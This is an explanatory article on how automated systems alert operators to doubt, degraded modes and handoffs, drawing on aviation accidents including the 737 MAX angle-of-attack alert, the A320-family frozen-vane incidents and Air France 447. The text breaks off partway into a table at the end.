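# How automation signals doubt, degradation and failure to human operators

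## What an operator needs to be told when automation fails

Automation is machinery or software that does a job a person would otherwise do. An autopilot holds an aircraft's height and heading, an infusion pump meters a drug into a vein, and a driving system keeps a car in its lane. Most of these systems have a human operator, who sets the goal, watches the results and takes over when the automation can't handle a situation. This works only if the operator learns of a problem early enough to act. Engineers therefore build in alerts, which are sounds, lights, vibrations or messages meant to draw the operator's attention to an abnormal condition. Aviation has the best documented experience with alerts, largely because accident investigators publish their findings.

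Randall Mumaw's *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents* (2017), written for NASA, reviews 46 airline accidents from 1998 to 2014. In the vast majority, the crew either got no alert about the hazard or got a relevant one that didn't help them enough. A sample of accidents makes alerts look worse than they are, because it excludes flights saved by a good alert, but it still shows where alerts go wrong.

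### Three different messages

An operator may need to know that the automation's output could be wrong, that the automation can do less than before, or that a person must act now. People often treat these messages as one, but they call for quite different behaviour.

When automation signals uncertainty ("this may be wrong"), the operator needs to check the output against other evidence and rely on it less, but often doesn't need to act immediately. When it signals degraded capability ("this system can do less than before"), the operator needs to change plans for as long as the loss lasts. For example, if a flight computer loses the function that normally stops the pilot from slowing the aircraft into a stall, the automation still works in a degraded mode, but the pilot has to guard against the stall, perhaps for the rest of the flight. A handoff ("you must act now") transfers control or a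 decision to the operator, who has to respond by a deadline.

Operators may respond wrongly when one kind of message is presented as another. If a lost protection appears as one line in a list, the crew may keep flying as though they still had it, a problem that became widely known after the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. If every doubtful reading triggers a demand for action, operators learn to ignore the demands. If a handoff reads like a status report, the operator may not realize they need to take over, leaving nobody in control.

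Existing standards cover all three, but unevenly. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. One of these, a NASA standard, calls for systems to report drops in performance, the uncertainty in any projection of their future state, and mode changes in safety-critical operations. When a system passes its safety threshold, it must either protect itself or ask the operator to take control. Of the 361 requirements, 35 deal with showing a system's status and 10 with mode changes, but only three deal with telling the user that a problem is beyond what a decision aid (software that recommends a course of action) can handle. These counts depend on which documents the team chose, so they are only a rough guide to what standards writers worry about.

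### From the fault to the response

Each of these messages helps only if several steps succeed. Something must detect the fault, and the system must be set up to announce it. The operator must then notice the alert among whatever else is sounding or flashing, understand wording that somebody chose years earlier, and act before time runs out.

Detection fails when no sensor covers the fault, or when one fault disables both a function and the alert that should report its loss. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, asks manufacturers to look for the second kind of failure. Its guidance on cockpit alerts, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), treats the whole path from sensor through processing to display as a single alerting function, so manufacturers can't use a good display to justify a bad sensor.

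Designers decide whether the system announces a failure, and either choice can be reasonable. Under FAA guidance, the failure of one sensor among several may not need an alert, but the failure of a system's only sensor should produce one. Designers also write logic to inhibit alerts, or hold them back, in certain conditions. Problems arise when a needed alert is missing or doesn't work, as with the sensor-disagreement alert that was inoperative on most Boeing 737 MAX aircraft.

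In tightly connected aircraft systems, one failure can set off several alerts because each connected system registers it separately, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, explained in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Competing alerts can narrow a pilot's attention and delay the most important response.

The wording of an alert matters because the crew uses it to find the right checklist. In guidance compiled by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), a text message has three parts: the general heading (HYD for hydraulics), the subsystem or location (left or right) and the nature of the trouble (FAIL, HOT, LOW). The FAA advises against starting a spoken message with "don't", since a pilot who misses that word hears the opposite instruction.

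Designers have the least control over the last step, the operator's response. FAA guidance has let manufacturers assume that pilots will respond to a failure promptly and correctly, but the NTSB found that the crews in two fatal accidents did not respond as the manufacturer had assumed. Mumaw's classification divides the response into understanding the alert, choosing an action, setting priorities and carrying the action out. A pilot can understand the alert and still not have enough time to complete the other steps.

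Researchers call a failure with no alert a miss, and an alert with no failure a false alarm. The FAA calls an unwanted alert a "false alert" if it comes from a fault in the alerting system, and a "nuisance alert" if the system is working as designed but the alert is inappropriate for the situation. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives a hospital example of a nuisance alert. A marathon runner's resting heart rate can be below the alarm threshold, so the alarm keeps going off even though the runner's heart is healthy.

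A silent failure is one that the automation does not announce, usually because it has not detected the failure. Silence can do more harm than a simple lack of information would, because operators take it to mean that all is well. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a weak form of automation bias in which people follow a system's cues, or its silence, without checking readily available contrary evidence.

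### Warning, caution, advisory

US law grades cockpit alerts by urgency. The rule is section 25.1322 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), which applies to large transport aircraft. The current text, set out in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), took effect in January 2011. It has three levels:

- A warning is for conditions that need the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response. Its colour is red.
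- A caution also needs immediate awareness, but the response can come later. Its colour is amber or yellow.
- An advisory needs awareness and may need a later response. It can be any colour except red or green.

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for instance with a light and a tone. For the most urgent warnings, such as those for nearby terrain, FAA guidance also recommends a voice or sound unique to that danger, so the pilot can tell what is wrong without looking elsewhere.

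The rule also requires an alert to give the crew the information they need to identify the abnormal condition and determine what to do, if anything. They must be able to detect and understand the alert in all foreseeable conditions, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided". A manufacturer therefore can't show that an alert is clear by testing it alone in a quiet simulator if, in service, it will arrive with four others.

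The rule also covers false and nuisance alerts. Designers must prevent inappropriate alerts and give the crew a way to suppress an attention-getting signal that malfunctions and interferes with flying. Suppressing the signal must not be so easy that a pilot does it by reflex, and the cockpit must show unmistakably that it has been suppressed.

Urgency and kind of message are separate, though. A handoff will normally be a warning, and the FAA lists autopilot disconnection among its examples. A degraded mode could belong at any level, depending on what the aircraft has lost. Uncertainty doesn't clearly fit any level, because the FAA's guidance reserves alerts for abnormal conditions and events that the crew needs to know about, and a reading that is probably right but possibly wrong fits that description badly.

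### Norman's argument and China Airlines 006

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, which the Royal Society published in 1990, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) blamed accidents on poor feedback. Many critics in the 1980s had blamed "overautomation", meaning that machines had taken over too much. Norman argued that automation worked well in normal conditions but gave people too little information about what it was doing, so they were unprepared to take over when it reached its limits.

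Norman's best-known case is China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985. The details come from the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). At 41,000 feet the outermost engine on the right failed to speed up with the others and flamed out about a minute and a half later. The uneven thrust tended to swing and roll the aircraft to the right. The autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel left, at first by 6 to 10 degrees and eventually by 22.9. It could not use the rudder, which is the proper way to correct for uneven thrust.

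Meanwhile the captain was watching the airspeed fall, and about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the trouble began, disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. By then the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right. It went into a dive, and the crew regained stable flight only at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

The flight engineer reported the engine problem to the captain almost at once, although Norman's short version leaves the impression that the crew didn't know anything was wrong. But the autopilot hid the growing effort needed to keep the wings level, and so how close the aircraft was to going out of control. The NTSB agreed that the autopilot had masked this, but gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor the flight instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot contributing.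 The training manual's procedure after an engine failure was to disengage the autopilot and trim the rudder.

Both readings can be right, but the NTSB's facts limit Norman's. The captain missed a steep bank on the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level and sits right beside the airspeed indicator. The captain would probably have missed another quiet display too, but might have noticed a remark that interrupted while the aircraft was still level.

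Norman wanted automation to remark on problems as a crew member would. He imagines a captain who hands the aircraft to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As the controls needed increasing correction, the first officer would probably say so and wonder aloud why. In another case in the paper, an autopilot quietly corrected for a massive fuel leak that was unbalancing the wings. The crew caught the leak because the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading without knowing what it meant. The captain then noticed that the control wheel was cocked to one side, a sign of the problem that had been there all along. When Norman took part in an informal re-run of the incident in a simulator, the flight engineer missed the tilted wheel again, despite having read the accident report.

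People don't always speak up either. Norman describes a 1979 commuter crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The captain had become incapacitated, but the first officer wasn't concerned when his callouts went unanswered, because this captain rarely answered. When captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach in a United Airlines simulator study, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman uses these cases to show that missing feedback is dangerous with or without automation, which seems fair. They also suggest that the talkative first officer in the thought experiment is a little idealised.

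Norman acknowledged that nobody knew how to build the remedy, a program that notices any unusual trend, including ones nobody has thought of. Writing a program that watches for a specific trend, such as a steadily turning control wheel, is easy. Adding ordinary alarms didn't solve the problem, because each instrument sounded at its own single threshold and the result was noise. Norman argued that designers leave feedback out because the automation doesn't need it to do its job. A later Norman essay argued that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly there, because supervisors come to expect it to work and grow complacent.

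### Strong, silent and wrong

David Woods and Nadine Sarter, who studied pilots' difficulties with highly automated cockpits, described automation that fits this pattern in 2000 as "strong, silent, difficult to direct". Strong automation has the authority to act on its own. It is silent if operators can't easily see what it is doing or what it will do next, and difficult to direct if changing its behaviour is clumsy, especially when time is short. The autopilot on flight 006 was silent in this sense, although it was easy to switch off.

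Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, restated the account and added that a machine acts on a model of the world but can't detect whether that model is accurate. If a bad sensor gives it false data, it forcefully takes actions that suit the situation in its model rather than the real one. Their main case is the pair of 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

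The autopilot on flight 006 had a roughly correct model of the aircraft's state, and an engineer could have made it report how hard it was working. But automation with a wrong model can't report the error, because it detects either nothing abnormal or an emergency that doesn't exist. Jalaeian and colleagues conclude that displays must let people see a mismatch between the automation's model and the world even when the automation has not detected one, for instance by showing the data the system is using next to data from other sources. This advice is sensible, but they say their guidelines, which they refined with feedback from 21 practitioners, still need testing in practice.

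### Written rules and learned behaviour

All the automation described so far follows rules that engineers wrote. An autopilot measures the bank angle, compares it with the angle it should hold and moves the controls to correct the difference. Because engineers wrote the rules, they can work through what happens if a sensor sticks or an engine stops, and add an alert for each case. This method misses failures that nobody listed, but when a rule-based system goes wrong, an engineer can usually trace the behaviour to a broken part, a bad input or a rule that did not fit the situation.

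A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. To build one that recognises pedestrians, developers give a program many labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so there is no list of conditions to attach alerts to. Ordinary checks can still catch a dead camera or a broken cable, and real products usually include such checks around the learned part. They help much less when the camera and computer work but the system mistakes a person for a shadow. The wrong answer has the same form as a correct one, and any confidence score that comes with it is also produced by the training.

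## How aircraft detect a faulty sensor, and why 737 MAX crews got no disagree alert

Rule-based automation has a simpler version of this problem when a sensor fails. A dead sensor is as easy to detect as a dead camera, but one that has jammed or slipped out of calibration keeps sending plausible readings. No single reading shows that the sensor is wrong, so engineers have to compare it with another sensor's reading or with the value calculated from physics for that moment.

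The sensor at issue in the two 737 MAX crashes measures the angle of attack (AOA), which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too high, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls, which means it loses lift. A small vane on each side of the nose aligns with the airflow, and the aircraft's computers read the angle from the vane's position. The computers use this angle to warn of a stall and to calculate airspeed and altitude, so one bad vane can cause errors in several instruments at once.

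### Two sensors, three sensors and a physical check

A computer can compare the readings from two vanes. If the left vane reads 25 degrees and the right reads 5, at least one is wrong. The computer cannot determine which, because the difference would be the same whether the left vane read 20 degrees too high or the right vane 20 degrees too low. It can only report the disagreement or ignore both vanes. The comparison also needs some tolerance, because the fuselage disturbs the air around it, so working vanes on opposite sides rarely match exactly, and a gust can briefly make their readings differ more.

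With three vanes, the computers can identify one that disagrees with the other two. On the Airbus A321, according to Germany's accident investigator, the BFU (2015), the flight control computers average the three angles and reject any vane that differs from the average by more than a set limit. If the vanes read 5, 5 and 25 degrees, the average is about 11.7, so the third vane is 13.3 degrees from the average and the other two are each 6.7 degrees from it. Whenever two vanes agree exactly, the third is twice as far from the average as they are, so it crosses the limit first. As long as vanes 1 and 2 both pass this test, the computers use only those two in further calculations.

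A plausibility check tests a vane's reading against the physics of flight. An aircraft in fast, level flight must have a small angle of attack, because at a large one its wings would produce far more lift than it needs. A vane that reads 25 degrees in those conditions is wrong, so the check can identify the bad vane even when there are only two. However, engineers have to work out how a healthy vane behaves in each phase of flight, and the check will miss a wrong reading that looks normal.

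When the computers detect a bad reading, they can alert the crew, stop using the reading, or both. On the MAX as Boeing first built it, a disagreement between the vanes was supposed to produce a message, but other systems could still use the bad reading.

### The 10-degree rule on the two MAX flights

The AOA DISAGREE message appears on the flight display when the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 continuous seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, gives the fullest account of the alert's history. Boeing made the alert standard on the previous generation of 737 in 2006, after a customer asked for it, and meant to make it standard on the MAX too.

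Both 737 MAX flights that crashed easily met the conditions for a disagree alert. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed on 29 October 2018, the flight recorder showed the vanes about 20 degrees apart, twice the 10-degree limit. Mechanics had fitted a refurbished left vane the day before, and it was off by 21 degrees. A calibration error of this kind doesn't come and go, so the disagreement lasted for most of the 13-minute flight, far longer than the required 10 seconds. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff on 10 March 2019, the vanes came to differ by 59.2 degrees, almost six times the limit, and the gap lasted for minutes.

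Neither crew saw the disagree alert, because on the MAX it worked only with an optional dial called the AOA indicator, which neither airline had bought.

The bad vane also triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software new to Boeing's airliners that pushes the nose down when the angle of attack reads too high. MCAS relied on one vane and did not compare its reading with the other vane's. It pushed both aircraft into dives from which their crews could not recover.

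### How the alert came to depend on an option

Boeing hired a supplier, Rockwell Collins (now Collins Aerospace), to write the display software. In January 2014, a joint review produced a Boeing requirement that tied the alert to the optional indicator. In June, Collins noticed that another set of requirements didn't include this link and asked Boeing to clarify. Boeing answered in November that the alert should not depend on the indicator. Collins followed this instruction in the versions it delivered in January and April 2015, so with those versions the alert would have worked on every MAX.

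A fix for a different problem then broke the AOA DISAGREE alert. In May 2015 Boeing reported that the alert could appear at the same time as the AOA fail flag, which shows that one side has no valid reading. The two should never appear together, because comparing a valid reading with an invalid one is meaningless. In July Collins changed the software to check for the AOA indicator before displaying the alert. On aircraft without the indicator, that check always failed, so the alert could never appear. Boeing's testers confirmed that the change had solved the problem with the flag, and Boeing closed the report on 29 July. Nobody at Boeing seems to have noticed the side effect. Most aircraft turned out to lack the optional indicator, and a test on one of them would probably have exposed the fault.

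Much of this chronology comes from a letter by Collins's attorney, and Collins had an obvious interest in how the events were presented. But the letter cites dated review records, and Boeing's public account is compatible with it. In a statement on 5 May 2019, Boeing (2019) said that the software "delivered to Boeing" had linked the alert to the indicator. This is accurate but omits that Boeing itself had asked for the link in January 2014 and had tested and accepted the July 2015 fix.

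Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. After an internal review, the company concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety and that the repair could wait for a software update planned for 2020, when it expected the larger MAX 10 to enter service. A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed.

On 5 October 2017 a Boeing employee wrote to a colleague, "I still think we need a bulletin" to tell pilots what they might be missing. The colleague preferred a Fleet Team Digest, a notice to airlines, because the company did not consider the inoperative alert a safety issue and pilots had no procedure for it. Boeing drafted the digest but never sent it. When a member of Congress asked about this two years later, John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, said he was "not sure why" the company had not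 notified customers.

Boeing's manuals described a working alert. The manual it issued for Lion Air on 16 August 2018, a year after the discovery, pictured the message and explained the 10-degree rule. Pilots who had read such a manual could reasonably take the absence of the message to mean that the vanes agreed. Boeing had delivered about 250 MAX aircraft by November 2018, and more than 80 percent lacked the indicator, so the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure estimates that about 200 were flying without a working alert.

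After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent Collins revised software requirements on 14 November 2018, and the FAA certified the new software a little over three months later, on 25 February 2019. The work might have taken longer in 2017, without the urgency created by a crash, but the plan to wait until 2020 seems to have reflected the fix's low priority more than its difficulty. Boeing had delivered only one aircraft with the new software when the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March.

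### Whether the alert mattered to safety

Boeing and the FAA both held that the disagree alert was not critical to safety. Boeing argued that pilots fly by primary readings such as airspeed, attitude and altitude, that checklists and training rely on these readings, and that the alert offers "supplemental information only". It also told the House committee that the alert was never meant to prompt a specific action by the crew. Boeing's Safety Review Board reconsidered the question in December 2018, after the first crash, and reached the same conclusion. In February 2019 an FAA board agreed that the missing alert did not create an unsafe condition.

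The FAA nevertheless said that Boeing had been required to provide a working alert. Once the agency approves a feature as part of an aircraft's design, every aircraft built to that design must have it, even if it isn't needed for safety. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee in October 2019 that the company had made a mistake.

Indonesian investigators took the missing alert more seriously. In their final report on Lion Air 610, they pointed out that crews would not know the message could not appear. This denied them valid information about what was going wrong, which the investigators thought would contribute to "a significant reduction in situational awareness", meaning the pilots' grasp of what was happening to the aircraft.

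The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites this finding with approval and calls Boeing's handling of the alert deeply disturbing. But it concedes that Boeing's actions "may not have directly jeopardized the safety of any aircraft", and treats the episode mainly as evidence of a culture of withholding information.

Boeing's argument relies on a narrow view of what alerts are for. An alert that calls for no particular action can still be useful if it helps pilots recognize that several strange readings share one cause. Boeing accepted this in its submission to the committee, writing that the alert "would help in understanding flight deck effects" of an undetected vane failure. That understanding seems relevant to safety, though this doesn't establish that it would have saved either aircraft.

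### What a working alert would have changed

The best evidence comes from the flight before Lion Air 610, when the same aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018 with the same faulty vane. The crew got messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran throughout the flight. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew stopped it by switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, reportedly at the suggestion of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

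One crew survived this fault without the alert, apparently because they knew which switch to use. AOA DISAGREE would not have identified that switch or the faulty vane. It also could not have pointed them to MCAS, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and most MAX pilots did not know it existed. The crew of flight 610 would have had one more message to read while dealing with several others.

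The timing of an AOA DISAGREE alert might have helped crews slightly. MCAS operated only with the flaps retracted, and pilots retract them some time after takeoff, so a vane that was already wrong at takeoff should have triggered the alert before MCAS first moved the nose. A crew with a minute's notice that one vane was bad might have been less inclined to believe the stick shaker, although no procedure required them to prepare for anything else.

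The alert could have helped more on the ground. After landing in Jakarta, the captain told an engineer about a problem and made an entry in the maintenance log, but did not mention the switches or the stick shaker, which had run for the whole flight. Xtra Aerospace, the Florida firm that refurbished the vane, had tested and approved it in November 2017 without catching the error, and the installation test in Denpasar had missed it too. An AOA DISAGREE message would have pointed to the type of sensor that mechanics had just replaced, and might have led them to the vane before flight 610 left. But the captain would have had to report the message, and might have left it out as well.

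The alert is somewhat more likely to have helped in flight on Ethiopian 302. On 6 November 2018, Boeing issued a bulletin warning pilots that a false angle of attack reading could cause the aircraft to pitch nose down, and the FAA followed with a directive the next day. Both listed AOA DISAGREE as a possible sign, if the aircraft had the optional indicator. By March 2019, pilots had read about the danger and had a procedure for it, so the alert might have helped the crew recognise the fault sooner. But they had only six minutes, and the alert would not have switched off MCAS.

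### Three vanes, two of them frozen

A third vane could let the computers outvote a faulty one. Aircraft in the Airbus A320 family have three vanes, but two flights show how this arrangement can fail.

On 27 November 2008, an XL Airways Germany A320 left Perpignan as flight 888T, a check flight before its planned return to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack vanes, and water got into two of them. According to the *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, the French accident investigator, vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed where they were. James Albright, who reproduces the findings of the BEA's final report, gives their angles as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The monitoring system gave no warning because the two vanes had frozen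 at almost the same time and nearly the same angle.

The crew then set out to test the protection that should stop an A320 from stalling. In this test, the pilot slows the aircraft, which raises the angle of attack until the computers intervene. Both vanes were stuck at a cruising angle, so the computers never detected the rise. The frozen vanes also corrupted the limit speeds on the pilots' display, the speeds at which the protection should take effect. Because the computed angle no longer changed, these limits fell in proportion to the airspeed and stayed below it as the aircraft slowed.

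The third vane still worked and triggered a stall warning at 99 knots, but the aircraft was only about 2,900 feet above the sea. The recordings ended 62 seconds later, and all seven people on board died. The BEA blamed the crew's decision to improvise the test as well as the frozen vanes. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that Airbus's manual for such flights forbids the test below about 10,000 feet.

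One system on the aircraft did detect the contradiction. In level flight, lift equals weight, and lift depends on the angle of attack and the square of the airspeed. One computer used this relationship to estimate the aircraft's weight, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the takeoff weight. With the angle reading stuck and the flaps unchanged, slowing from 250 to 180 knots would cut the first estimate almost in half, since (180/250)² is about 0.52. When the two estimates diverged, the message CHECK GW (for gross weight) appeared on a small screen used for entering flight data. The comparison was in effect a plausibility check on the vanes, but the crew did not notice the message, and its wording would have directed them to the weight instead.

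Six years later, on 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, took off from Bilbao in the rain. Eight minutes into the flight, its vanes 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees. This did no harm at first, because that angle was normal for a climb. But the angle that triggers the stall protection falls as the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, rises. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot near 31,000 feet, the trigger angle had fallen to 4.2 degrees, just below the frozen reading. The computers pushed the nose down, although the aircraft wasn't stalling.

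The co-pilot pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. EASA's *Navigation* (2018), a directive from the European regulator, explains that a dive can raise the Mach number, which lowers the trigger angle further, so the computers keep pushing the nose down. In the worst case, even full back stick cannot stop this.

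About a minute after the nose-down push began, the computers rejected the third vane, the only one that was working. Voting rejects the vane whose reading is furthest from the average, which is the faulty one only if most of the vanes are right. Suppose the true angle was 1.5 degrees while the two frozen vanes read 4.5. The average is 3.5, so the frozen vanes are one degree away from it and the working vane is two degrees away.

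The vote also misled the technicians on the ground, who were exchanging text messages with the crew. The aircraft's maintenance system showed a fault message for vane 3, and they first suggested turning off the unit that processed its data. This changed nothing. The technicians then reviewed the measured angles and suggested that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen. When the crew turned off the unit for vane 2, the flight controls changed to a mode without the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally again. By then the crew had been holding the stick back for most of an hour. The raw angles proved more useful than the result of the vote. The aircraft had automatically sent all three to the ground about 40 minutes before the technicians reached the right diagnosis.

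Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes supposedly independent components fail together. Voting relies on sensors failing independently. If, for illustration, each vane has a one-in-a-thousand chance of jamming on a flight, two particular vanes should jam together once in a million flights. But rain or a jet of water reaches several vanes at once, and their probabilities can then no longer simply be multiplied. (Learned models with similar training can share errors in a similar way.) Adding a third vane doesn't guarantee that one will keep working. In 2012 all the vanes on an Airbus A330 jammed during a climb, and EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012) introduced an emergency procedure for blocked vanes on the A320 family.

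Comparing sensors can still catch a fault with a shared cause if the sensors go wrong in different ways. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, examined a flight on which blocked drain holes corrupted all three airspeed systems at various times. The crew did not notice the false speeds, but the aircraft's computers detected them, disconnected the autopilot and produced alerts. Frozen vanes are harder to catch by comparison because they tend to stop at the angle the aircraft was flying when the water froze, so their readings are almost the same and look normal.

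After flight 1829, regulators required changes to both the vanes and the software that monitors them. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* attributed the jam to water freezing at the vanes. EASA required airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's vanes, if they were of the affected types, with a newer model designed to handle heavy rain better. It allowed another manufacturer's vane to remain in the standby position. EASA said it based these decisions on how well each type withstood the weather, but mixing designs also makes it less likely that all three vanes will jam together. The FAA also required flight control software that better detects blocked vanes, including several at once.

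### Checking how each vane behaves

Boeing's newest system for the MAX keeps the two physical vanes and checks each one against the behaviour that engineers expect from it. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) calls it the enhanced angle-of-attack system. It has five software monitors, of which Boeing describes three:

- As the nose rises at takeoff, each vane should swing briefly to a high angle.
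- Once the aircraft has built up enough speed after takeoff, each vane should read close to zero.
- A vane that hits a bird may swing to a very high angle and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice, so this combination indicates damage.

If a vane fails one of these checks, the software blocks its data from reaching other systems or substitutes a default value. The message "AOA FAIL" then appears on the pilots' main displays and identifies the left or right vane, whereas AOA DISAGREE leaves the crew to work out which side to distrust. A vane with Lion Air's 21-degree error would read about 21 degrees when the second monitor's expected value is roughly zero, so the software should reject it soon after takeoff.

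The upgrade also adds a switch that lets pilots turn off the stick shaker, which falsely warned of a stall on both accident flights. Canada's regulator held that the constant noise and vibration make it harder to keep flying safely, and it required a way to disable the shaker when it approved the MAX's return to service. A crew could mistakenly silence a genuine stall warning. Boeing's engineers describe the switch as a backup for faults the monitors miss, so that the crew can work through a checklist in relative quiet.

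To test the monitors, Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation for vane failures. They concluded that at least one monitor would have caught each failure they found. This is good evidence that the monitors miss few failures, because the failures happened in real service. But the engineers designed the monitors knowing how vanes had failed before, so a new kind of failure could still get through. For example, a vane that froze at a normal cruising angle would not obviously trip any of the three monitors described above. Boeing gives no figure for false alarms, though it could have calculated one from the same records, since almost all of those flights had healthy vanes. False alarms also matter to pilots, because a false AOA FAIL would take away good data.

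US law now requires the upgrade. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that Congress set two deadlines, both counted from the certification of the MAX 10. The FAA approved the smaller MAX 7 first, on 3 August 2026, with updates to its flight control software and crew alerts (FAA, 2026), but this did not affect the deadlines. It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that newly built MAX aircraft must have the enhanced system and a means of silencing stall and overspeed warnings from October 2027, and existing ones must have both by October 2029.

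According to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, Boeing must pay for the changes. The retrofit requires new hardware and software, so it will take time to reach the whole fleet. Until an airline installs it, a MAX crew with a faulty AOA vane must rely on the repaired AOA DISAGREE alert and work out which side's reading is wrong.

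## The stall warning on Air France 447 and the announcement of a degraded mode

On Air France flight 447, unlike on the 737 MAX flights, the computers detected the sensor fault within about a second, and the stall warning worked as designed. The crew still stalled an Airbus A330 with working engines and controls, and it fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. All 228 people on board died. The fullest account is the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), which relies on flight recorders recovered from the seabed almost two years after the crash.

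The original fault was minor and brief. An aircraft measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes in which the oncoming air builds up pressure. Computers calculate the speed from the difference between this pressure and the static pressure of the surrounding air. At 35,000 feet the aircraft probably met more ice crystals than the probes' heaters could melt. The crystals blocked the tubes, the pressure inside fell and the measured speed dropped sharply. In one BEA example, an A330 flying at 272 knots would show 97. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two. On flight 447 the left-hand display showed a wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most.

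### From the autopilot alarm to the stall

The captain had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes before the trouble started, so two co-pilots were at the controls. At 2:10:05, Universal Time, the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn a pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, an A330 won't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law lacks this protection, so the pilot has to rely on a stall warning, which consists of a synthetic voice calling "stall, stall", a cricket sound and a general warning light.

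The co-pilot in the right seat took over, struggled with a roll to the right and pulled the nose up. About five seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning sounded for 0.9 seconds, and soon after for another 0.4. "What is that?" asked the other co-pilot, who then announced that they had lost the speeds and that the aircraft was in alternate law. This co-pilot also noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb.

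At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The aircraft was near 37,500 feet with an angle of attack of about 6 degrees. The pilot flying set full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, slowed and began to fall. Neither co-pilot ever mentioned the warning or the buffet (the shaking that comes with a stall). When the captain returned at 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. A few seconds later the warning stopped.

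The two early bursts were shorter than they should have been. The angle that triggers the warning depends on the Mach number, and in cruise it is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal flying angle. With all three probes iced up, the computers calculated a Mach number that was far too low, which probably raised the trigger angle to about 10 degrees and cut the warning off. According to the BEA's reconstruction, the crew heard 1.3 seconds of a stall warning that should have sounded for about four seconds more. A voice that breaks off partway through a word sounds like a glitch. Pilots in similar incidents had mostly thought the stall warning irrelevant, often with some reason, because in alternate law a gust can set it off briefly while the aircraft is flying safely.

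### Why the warning stopped during the stall

An angle-of-attack vane gives a meaningful reading only if enough air flows past it. To avoid spurious warnings, the A330's designers had the computers treat all three angle readings as invalid whenever all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. The warning computer compares the highest valid angle with the trigger angle, so if no angle is valid, the warning does not sound.

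An A330 can't fly anywhere near as slowly as the rule's 60 knots, but its measured speed can fall below that in a stall. Flight 447 was falling with its nose up, so the air met it from about 40 degrees below, and a forward-facing probe registers too little pressure from air at that angle. The last recorded descent rate and ground speed together imply a real speed of about 150 knots, ignoring wind, which is much higher than the measured speed. The stall thus caused the low readings that silenced the stall warning.

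About half a minute after the captain returned, the pilot flying lowered the nose, which is how a pilot recovers from a stall. The measured speeds rose above the limit, and the warning came back because the angle of attack, though lower, was still above 35 degrees. The warning restarted ten times before the crash. On at least two of these occasions the pilot flying raised the nose, which silenced it again, so anyone judging their actions by the alarm would have learned the opposite of the correct response.

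| State of the alarm | What it meant in the logic | What a pilot could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Silent at normal speed | Every valid angle is below the trigger angle | The aircraft isn't close to a stall |
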